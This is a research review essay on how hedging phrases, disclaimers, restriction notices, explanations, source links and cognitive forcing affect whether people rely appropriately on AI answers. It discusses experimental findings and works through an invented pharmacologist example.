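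Wording can affect reliance more than a designer might expect. In the trivia experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase had only about 25 judgments. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" were 32 points apart.

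People's reactions also depend on the setting. In Kim and colleagues' medical study, participants still gave the same answer as the AI 73.4% of the time when its response began with a first-person hedge. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance based on that study, recommends such phrases but advises designers to test them with a product's users because they can backfire. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that", although the study tested only hedges without numbers. If a company has a reliable figure, putting it next to the phrase at least gives all readers the same number to interpret.

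### Answers without a warning

When only some answers have warnings, users may assume that the rest are safe. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with news headlines, which they called the implied truth effect. People judged false headlines without warnings to be more accurate when other false headlines had warnings than when none did.

Some extra trust in unmarked answers is justified if the warnings are good. In the example at the start of this section, an answer without a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for answers in general. But users may trust unmarked answers too much if they treat 10% as zero, or if the warning depends on something other than the chance of error. A fallback notice, for example, depends on the topic of the request. If the pharmacologist sees no notice, they can conclude that Fable 5.2 answered, but the answer may still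 be wrong.

A rough comparison using Kim and colleagues' results shows little sign of an implied truth effect, in which hedging some AI answers makes people more likely to accept the unhedged ones. People who never saw hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time. Among people who saw hedges on half the answers, agreement with the unhedged half was 79.5% when the hedges were in the first person and 84.7% when they were impersonal. However, the researchers didn't test this comparison, and eight questions may be too few for users to learn what a missing hedge means. Behzad and colleagues' experiment gives more reason for concern, because high accuracy figures made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

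A restriction's name could have a similar effect. "Safe mode" may refer to protection from attackers, but a user could take it to mean the answers are more reliable. "Supervised" may suggest a person is checking the work, when only a classifier is. None of these experiments tested such labels on a restricted AI, so this effect is a guess, but clear labels could easily prevent it. For OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a label such as "Web search uses saved pages only" would describe how the mode affects answers better than its name does.

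### Warnings people stop noticing

The experiments on hedges and disclaimers were short. Bo and colleagues' participants saw at most four disclaimers, while someone who gets 20 answers a day from a chatbot would see 600 in a month if every answer had one. The researchers warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore repeated warnings, but they didn't measure it. The closest measurement comes from Anthropic's test, in which people refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. People don't have to respond to a disclaimer, so they may well stop noticing it sooner.

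Many models now leave out medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, and in an average of 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models.

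The reported rate of disclaimers for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models tested that year, which included disclaimers on 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. Even if the other three models included none, a simple average would be about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did, in 908 answers that four models gave to patients' questions in July 2025. Of these answers, 97% advised the patient to consult a medical professional, and the advice was more pressing in urgent cases. So models seem to have dropped "I am an AI" more than "see a doctor". Advice to see a doctor is more useful to a patient, especially if the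 model also makes clear how soon to go.

Other counts vary so much that no single rate is reliable. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, but Sharma and colleagues found none in a late-2024 version's answers about mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on back pain and found a health disclaimer in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of image answers. The count can change with the definition of a disclaimer, the wording of the question and the type of image.

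Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Losing the old disclaimers may not have done much harm, because they seem to have followed the sensitivity of the topic more than the risk of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, a gap surely too large to be explained by differences in reliability alone. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

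### One notice in three framings

Risk framing is the choice of words, numbers or warnings used to present the likelihood and consequences of error. The table shows three framings of the pharmacologist's fallback notice. Each would begin "Opus 5 wrote this answer, not Fable 5.2." The accuracy figures and the doubt about solubility are invented.

| Framing | Rest of the notice | Likely effect on right answers | Likely effect on wrong answers |
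|---|---|---|---|
| General caution | "AI can make mistakes, so check important information." | Slightly fewer accepted at first, then little change | Slightly fewer accepted at first, then little change |
| Accuracy on the task | "On questions like this, Opus 5 was right 6 times in 10 in our tests, and Fable 5.2 was right 8 times in 10." | Fewer accepted from Opus 5 | Fewer accepted from Opus 5 |
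| Specific doubt | "The model is least sure that the second change keeps the drug soluble. Check that against measured data." | Little change, if the doubt is well placed | Fewer accepted where the doubt is right, perhaps more elsewhere |

The general caution might help a new user who has time to check, as the disclaimer did on Bo and colleagues' logic questions. It will probably stop helping once the pharmacologist has seen it many times, and it gives them no reason to treat Opus 5 differently from Fable 5.2.

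The accuracy figures should give the pharmacologist a reason to check Opus 5's answers more carefully than Fable's. But the figures don't show which Opus answers are wrong, so the pharmacologist will probably accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. There is also a risk of overcorrection, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. A pharmacologist who reads that Opus 5 is right "6 times in 10" may ignore it altogether and lose the six right answers.

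A warning about a specific claim could help most, because it identifies what to check and how. It could also do the most harm if it flags the wrong claim, since the pharmacologist may spend an hour on solubility and accept a toxic change elsewhere in the molecule. The accuracy figures are therefore the better default. The company should add specific warnings only after tests show that flagged claims are wrong much more often than unflagged ones.

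## Whether explanations alone calibrate trust

Unlike accuracy figures, an explanation might show the pharmacologist whether a particular answer from Opus 5 is wrong. Much of the research on explainable AI is based on the hypothesis that people who can see the reasoning behind an answer will notice when the reasoning is bad, and so accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If so, a bad explanation would serve as a warning, and the company wouldn't have to know in advance which answers need one.

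### When an explanation is evidence

This works only if explanations of wrong answers tend to look worse than explanations of right ones. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time, and its explanations look convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 72 right ones and 16 wrong ones have a convincing explanation. The chance that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is

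72 / (72 + 16) ≈ 82%.

So a user who reads a convincing explanation should be only 2 percentage points more confident than before. An unconvincing explanation is more informative. It accompanies 8 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so the chance that the answer is right falls to 67%. The answer is still twice as likely to be right as wrong, so a user who can't check it any other way should accept it, unless accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

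In the next table, only the share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation varies. The last column shows how many answers a user handles correctly by accepting those with convincing explanations and rejecting the rest.

| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | Chance of being right if convincing | Chance of being right if unconvincing | Handled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 67% | 76 |
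| 60% | 86% | 50% | 80 |
| 20% | 95% | 33% | 88 |

A user who accepts everything handles 80 answers correctly, so a user who judges answers by their explanations does better only if fewer than 60% of the wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. That share depends on the reader as well as the system, since a chemist may spot an impossible reaction in an explanation that convinces a layperson.

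### The first experiments

Early experiments suggested that explanations alone do not calibrate trust. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict incomes with help from an AI system. Seeing the system's confidence helped them calibrate their trust, but seeing which factors had influenced each prediction did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with a model whose workings were either visible or hidden. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

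Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave participants law school admission questions and product reviews, along with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, right or wrong. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reported that AI predictions tended to help people, but that explaining the predictions did not help them further.

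Most of these systems were small models that sorted cases into categories, and their explanations were highlighted words or lists of factors. A language model instead writes a paragraph arguing that its answer is correct. The paragraph doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached the answer, but it gives the reader claims to check.

### Explanations from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of this kind in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 adults in the US eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study answered it correctly. Every question came with a prepared response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response gave the answer alone or with an explanation, links to three sources,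 or both.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with Theta more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers reported no significant difference between the two increases and did not separately test the increase for wrong answers.

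Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses included an explanation but no sources, right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 on average and wrong ones 5.51. The explanations were equally convincing in both cases, so the typical reader could not use them to tell which answers were right. This result may overstate the problem, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for a given answer, right or wrong. A model may explain its own mistakes less smoothly, although the researchers thought these responses were much like ordinary ones.

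Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this study a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. People still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong responses that had explanations. The contradictions seem to have helped some people reject wrong answers, though they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

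A consistent explanation is also weak evidence that an answer is right. If an AI system is right 80% of the time and a quarter of its wrong answers contradict themselves, an answer with a consistent explanation has an 84% chance of being right.

Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as explanations were supposed to do, and the difference between these effects was significant. The links were real and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on. Most people (189 of 308) never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

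Explanations also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity, even when Theta was wrong and more questions would have been useful. In those cases, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time when Theta gave only its answer, but 27.6% of the time when it also gave an explanation.

Explanations could raise accuracy if the system were right more often. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have answered about 58% of questions correctly with the answer alone and 66% with an explanation. But they would have improved by accepting more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong, when most were right. Accepting every answer would have given them 80%.

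### When the error is in plain view

Two experiments published in 2026 looked more closely at why explanations fail to expose errors. In the first, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants judged each car, saw an AI system's verdict and then gave a final answer. The researchers had tampered with the system's inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had affected the verdict.

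The researchers counted how often the advice led people to correct a wrong judgment and how often it led them to abandon a right one. On average, each person made 0.6 helpful changes and 1.0 harmful ones, so the advice left people slightly worse off.

Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer harmful changes (a coefficient of −0.26), as the hypothesis predicts. But people who found the system transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Both beliefs were linked to more harmful changes, adding 0.21 and 0.22 for a total of +0.17. Overall, then, perceived transparency was linked to more harmful changes, and almost exactly as strongly to more helpful ones.

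The account is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers randomized only the explanations. The rest of the evidence is correlations with questionnaires that people filled in at the end, and people may have rated the system as competent because they had just followed it several times. In the most direct comparison, the correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was 0.105, which is not significant with 200 people. Matschak and colleagues have better evidence that trust is correlated with following bad advice than that the explanations caused anyone to follow it.

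In the second experiment, participants had all the information they needed to catch the AI system's mistakes. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and the AI system's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half also saw a chart of how five factors, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score.

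When a score was too low, the chart was also wrong, and anyone who compared it with the CV could see the error. For example, the chart showed one applicant's final grade and English lowering the score, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

People had some sense that the inaccurate scores were wrong, since their own ratings differed from those scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. But people who saw the charts gave ratings closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't. With accurate scores, the charts made no clear difference. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), though this feeling didn't help them catch its mistakes.

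The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. The paper also reports smaller p-values than its test statistics imply, although the corrected values would still be significant. The result still poses a problem for the hypothesis, because people with charts did worse on the cases where visible errors in the charts should have alerted them. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was trustworthy.

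Explanations may lead even people who enjoy effortful thinking to rely too much on AI. In an experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among people who do.

### What the meta-analyses measure

The available meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, measure different things, and none directly measures calibration. This limits what they can show about whether these experiments are unusual.

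*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) examines trust. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compares people's accuracy with and without explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much larger set of experiments, some of which included explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) updates Schemmer and colleagues' comparison.

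| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Evidence | Result for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | Trust | 90 studies | Correlation of about 0.19 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Accuracy compared with AI advice alone | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | Gain of 0.07 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Performance of people and AI together | 106 experiments, 370 effects | No significant difference |
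| Haag | Performance compared with AI advice alone | 27 articles (7,706 participants in this comparison) | Small gain |

Atf and Lewis call their correlation moderate in some places and weak in others. It is weak by the scale they cite and accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. But even a strong correlation wouldn't show that explanations calibrate trust.

Explanations may increase people's trust in a system by helping them recognize its right answers or by making all its answers more persuasive. Measuring average trust can't separate these effects, just as counting acceptances couldn't separate the effects of a general warning from those of a targeted one.

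Good calibration can reduce trust if people trusted a system too much to begin with. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that in older research on automation, trust counted as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness caused it. To test for that, researchers have to vary the system's quality and see whether people's reliance changes with it. A correlation between explanations and trust can't show calibration in this sense because it leaves out the system's quality.

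Performance is a better measure because accepting wrong answers lowers it. But explanations can raise accuracy just by making people accept more answers from a system that is usually right, as the calculation with Theta's answers showed. Even by this generous measure, explanations do little. Schemmer and colleagues found that people with explained AI advice did much better than people without AI (by 0.59 standard deviations), but hardly any of that gain seems to come from the explanations. They also counted confidence scores as explanations in several studies, so their average doesn't isolate the effect of showing reasons.

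Averages can hide large differences between tasks. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the effect in another study could plausibly range from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could help a lot or do real damage. Haag found that the type of explanation didn't account for the differences between studies. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller than the published one.

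The comparison in Vaccaro and colleagues is broader but less direct, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways. Their most useful finding is that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

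Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, users who can't judge an AI's answer often can't judge its explanation either, because the explanation doesn't supply the knowledge they need to evaluate it.

### What explanations are still good for

Calibrating a user's reliance is only one reason to explain an answer, and the others don't depend on these results. For example, people may need an explanation to contest a decision. If the explanation for a rejected loan application lists an income the applicant never had, they can appeal on that basis without estimating how often the system is wrong. Atf and Lewis make a similar distinction between describing a model's workings and giving people what they need to understand a result and challenge it.

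Explanations can also help hold a company accountable. An auditor who reads the explanations for a thousand decisions may find a pattern that no single applicant could see. The auditor has time to check the records too, and so is less likely to accept a plausible explanation of a wrong decision.

A third use of explanations is to help people learn. Haag notes that they may give people new insights into the task itself. Kim, Matschak, Hunsicker and their colleagues all measured decisions that people made while they could see the AI's output. Their experiments would have missed lasting learning that showed up weeks later, perhaps when a trainee worked without the AI.

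The best case for explanations calibrating trust comes from expert users. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), specialists did real tasks from their own fields with an AI system that gave either its prediction alone or its prediction with a heatmap marking the parts of the image that mattered to it. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. Someone who knows what a defect looks like can quickly inspect the marked spot. Explanations tied to specific evidence may help other users too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

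Expertise probably matters, but it doesn't guarantee calibrated trust. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participants when they averaged over all their experiments. A specialist also gains little from an explanation that takes longer to check than the answer itself.

### The case for giving up on them

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and a large group of colleagues from universities and companies (2026) argue that the problem is too deep for better explanations to fix. They object to using post-hoc explanations, which are added to a complex model after the fact, to build or calibrate users' trust. They exempt models simple enough to understand directly, and accept that explanation tools help developers find bugs.

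Their central argument is that an accurate explanation of a large neural network is too complicated for most users to follow, while one they can follow has to leave out or distort much of what the model did, and they can't tell how much. If an explanation could be both complete and easy to understand, the model wouldn't have been a black box in the first place. The simplifications also tend to be least accurate near a model's decision boundary, where a small change in the input would change the answer and users most need help.

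This is a good argument against treating an explanation as a report of what happened inside the model. It is a weaker argument against the explanations a chatbot gives, because a proof can be valid, and a reader can check it, even if the model found the result another way. Calibration depends on whether readers can detect bad arguments, and the experiments suggest that they often can't.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognize the bias, so they failed seriously as a safeguard. But the drop reflects the combined effect of the biased advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm.

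Their alternative is for experts to test AI systems and certify the ones that work, much as doctors prescribe acetaminophen without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Testing is necessary, but a certificate describes a system's average performance, and knowing the average hardly helped the participants in Behzad and colleagues' experiment. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a drug has a fixed list of uses, while people ask a chatbot about anything.

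Afroogh and colleagues are right that companies shouldn't rely on explanations to calibrate ordinary users' trust, so a company can't defend a weak answer by pointing out that the user saw the reasoning. People still need explanations to appeal decisions, audit systems and learn, so this isn't a reason to remove them.

### From explained answers to restriction notices

All these experiments tested explanations of an AI's answers rather than of its limits. The closest tests of giving reasons for a limit are the refusal studies by Wester, Zheng and their colleagues, which didn't measure reliance. How far the experiments' results apply to notices therefore depends on which of the mechanisms would still operate.

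The hypothesis that explanations alone calibrate trust depends on users being able to catch a wrong answer by finding a contradiction in its explanation. A restriction notice such as "An automated check flagged this as biology" contains no claim about the answer, so users can't use it to find a mistake.

The switch to another model is informative, though. In the invented figures from the pharmacologist's notice, Fable 5.2 is right 8 times in 10 and Opus 5 is right 6 times in 10. Suppose each model's explanations look convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

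| Model that answered | Chance of being right if the explanation is convincing | Chance of being right if it is unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 82% | 67% |
| Opus 5 | 63% | 43% |

An unconvincing answer from Fable is more likely to be right than a convincing one from Opus, so if the pharmacologist could know only the model's name or the explanation, the name would be more useful. Knowing the name also helps the pharmacologist interpret the explanation. A bad explanation is reason enough to reject an answer from Opus, which is then more likely to be wrong than right, but not an answer from Fable.

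Other mechanisms probably carry over, because they don't depend on what an explanation contains. If people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy, they could take a careful reason for a restriction the same way. The pharmacologist may think that a company so open about its safety checks must also have checked the answer. A plausible reason may also satisfy the pharmacologist, as explanations satisfied Theta's users, so that they don't question the answer or report a mistaken flag.

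Users may also misread what the reason refers to. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine took its responses as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. People who read a supporting argument that way could easily take "our safety system reviewed this request" to mean "our safety system reviewed this answer". Adding "The check did not test whether the answer is correct" would prevent this misreading.

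The shift of responsibility that Matschak and colleagues describe is harder to predict. A user who learns that a safety check has intervened may feel that the system is now in charge, as the drivers who heard "Car is braking" seem to have done. But a user who is told that a weaker model is in use also learns of a weakness, and could become more careful. The effect may well depend on the wording. Matschak and colleagues suggest telling users "Final decision authority remains with you", though they didn't test that sentence.

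A reason could also persuade people that the restriction is correct when it isn't. If a company shows the same explanation for every biology flag, users can't use it to tell a mistaken flag from a justified one, and most flags may be mistaken if dangerous requests are rare. Users who find the explanation reasonable will accept errors they could have appealed. A reason that identifies what triggered the flag, such as an attached file, at least gives them something to check.

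The experiments apply most directly to agents that ask for approval. When an agent explains why it wants to send an email or delete a folder, it is arguing for an action, much as Theta argued for an answer. A fluent argument will probably make users approve more actions, both good and bad. The property manager's request avoided this by giving facts that count against sending the draft: the plumber hadn't confirmed, and nobody could recall the email once it was sent.

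## What to add to an explanation so that reliance improves

Explanations seldom calibrate reliance by themselves. Designers can also make answers easier to check, get users to think before they see an answer, give them practice, or vary what the system shows according to how much the user trusts it. Each method has a drawback, usually that it takes more of the user's time. The evidence is strongest for making answers easier to check, although nearly all the experiments concern answers rather than restrictions.

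### Make the answer cheaper to check

The verification cost of an answer is the time and effort a user needs to find out whether it is right. A user who wants to save time should check an answer if

time to check < chance the answer is wrong × chance the check catches the error × time lost by acting on a wrong answer.

Suppose a bad suggestion would waste 10 hours of the pharmacologist's laboratory time, and a check catches half of all errors. In the invented figures from the fallback notice, Opus 5 is wrong 4 times in 10 and Fable 5.2 is wrong 2 times in 10. Before subtracting the time the check takes, checking an answer saves 2 hours on average for Opus (0.4 × 0.5 × 10) and 1 hour for Fable. If a check takes 90 minutes, the pharmacologist should check Opus's answers and accept Fable's unchecked. If the product shows the relevant measurements next to the suggestion, so that a check takes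 10 minutes, answers from both models are worth checking.

People seem to respond to how much effort it takes to check an AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

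In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes (50 squares by 50), it reduced overreliance, and a later experiment found the same. The explanation saved the most effort in large mazes because solving one takes a long time but following a line through it doesn't.

The format of the explanation also mattered. In medium and large mazes, participants who got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong answers than those who saw it as a line, and did no better than those who got no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. People check more when checking is easy or a mistake loses them more money, so overreliance isn't just carelessness.

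In the most extreme version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. But few real products could offer such a signal, because a system that knew where its reasoning had failed could usually correct the answer. The mazes were also unusually favorable because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A company is more likely to know that a model often gets a certain kind of claim wrong than that a particular claim is wrong.

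*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper lists 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation made verification possible, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, it also happened when people saw the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking but probably overstated, because deciding which explanations allowed verification took judgment, and the results had already been published.

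An explanation can also let users confirm a right answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. In a maze, a path through a wall shows that the AI's reasoning failed, but the exit it chose may still be right. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them isn't enough to verify the answer, but the shortest paths to all three would be. Fok offers this last example as a conjecture, but it has a practical use. A pharmacologist who asks which of three changes to a molecule is best needs data on all three, not just an argument for the recommended one.

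### Put the evidence where people will read it

Sources can make checking easier, and they improved reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, but most participants never opened a link. The user study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* removed most of the effort of checking by putting the evidence in the same window. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that study in full. In it, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, two documents that the AI had used were one click away. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened no documents at all.

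Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. These figures aren't comparable with the results for Theta, which look much worse, because participants here could choose "do more research" without penalty instead of using the verdict, whereas Theta's users had to commit to an answer. Every group also had the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents improved reliance.

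Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 51.8%. The second figure includes a control group whose "explanation" only restated the verdict; among people who got a real one, it was about 60%. Real explanations made no significant difference to reliance, but they did reduce reading. Of the people who didn't get one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of the others. An explanation can therefore replace some of the checking it should support, which is a reason to keep it short and put the evidence first.

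Evidence can also mislead people, including experts. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. Citing evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both which answers players chose and which were right. However, the 12% increase in appropriate switching that went with such citations is a correlation, and those explanations may have been better in other ways.

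A product should quote the sentence or figure that supports a specific claim, name its source, and let the user open it in context. A quotation that only looks relevant may persuade people as much as one that supports the claim.

### Make people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people, who had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from photos of meals and replace it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI recognized the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

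The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. Some people had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked each ingredient when the AI was wrong, with the three kinds of forcing combined.

| Ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
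|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| The right one | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with ordinary explained advice and 57% with forcing, so forcing must have lowered their accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that it fell from about 72% to 67%. If so, forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right, so it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 / (19 + 5)). This estimate is rough, but it suggests using forcing only for answers with a high risk of error.

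A more recent experiment had the opposite result. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues analyzed the decisions of 298 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. About half had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction, and they accepted significantly more of its wrong predictions than those who saw it immediately. The paper's summary understates this result by reporting only that there was no evidence that answering first reduced acceptance of wrong predictions.

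| | Buçinca and colleagues | Spillner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an ingredient in a photo | Predict a student's future |
| Possible answers | About 10 | 2 |
| Type of forcing | Answer first, wait or click | Answer first |
| AI's accuracy | 75% | 73% |
| Effect on overreliance | Fell from 64% to 48% | Rose |

The results may differ because the first combines three designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, but that doesn't prove that answering first works on its own.

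The tasks probably matter more. Someone can find the bread that the AI missed by looking hard at a photo, but studying a student's grades still can't show for sure whether the student will drop out. Thinking first about the grades therefore produces a guess, and it is reasonable to defer to the AI's prediction. This fits Fok's argument about verification.

The number of possible answers may also have mattered. With only two, if a person's own answer and the AI's are both wrong, they are the same, so the AI seems to confirm the mistake. People may find a wrong answer harder to give up once they have committed to it and the AI has agreed. Similarly, in *AI, Take the Wheel*, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer from its other AI 64.5% of the time. Spillner and colleagues suggest instead that people who had worked on a first answer became more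 open to the AI's view. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also used imaginary stakes and didn't tell participants during the task whether they had been right.

Other evidence is mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who gave their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, which is desirable if the AI is often wrong. Like the radiologists, the pharmacologist knows enough to form a good first opinion. For an expensive decision, it is reasonable to ask the pharmacologist to write down the change they would make before reading Opus's suggestion, but the experiments don't establish that this would help.

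Forcing also takes time and annoys people. In the graduation study, the group that answered first averaged 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.8 for the others. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also found that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so designers who choose a version by its popularity may end up with the least protective one.

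Forcing may also help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helps others, but the evidence is weak. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, forcing raised these people's accuracy from 2% to 11% when the advice was wrong. Other people's accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the easier task of finding the ingredient, the two groups gained about equally.

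### Give people practice and feedback

Practice could help people learn when to rely on a system, if they find out whether its answers were right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, trivia teams started with no information about their AI partners. As they played, their success rate at picking the right answer when their two AIs disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

Learning may not explain all of that gain, because the later rounds included playoffs, by which point weaker teams had dropped out, and teams could choose different AI partners for each round. But the teams didn't simply learn to defer, because a player who defers must still decide which AI to believe when two disagree.

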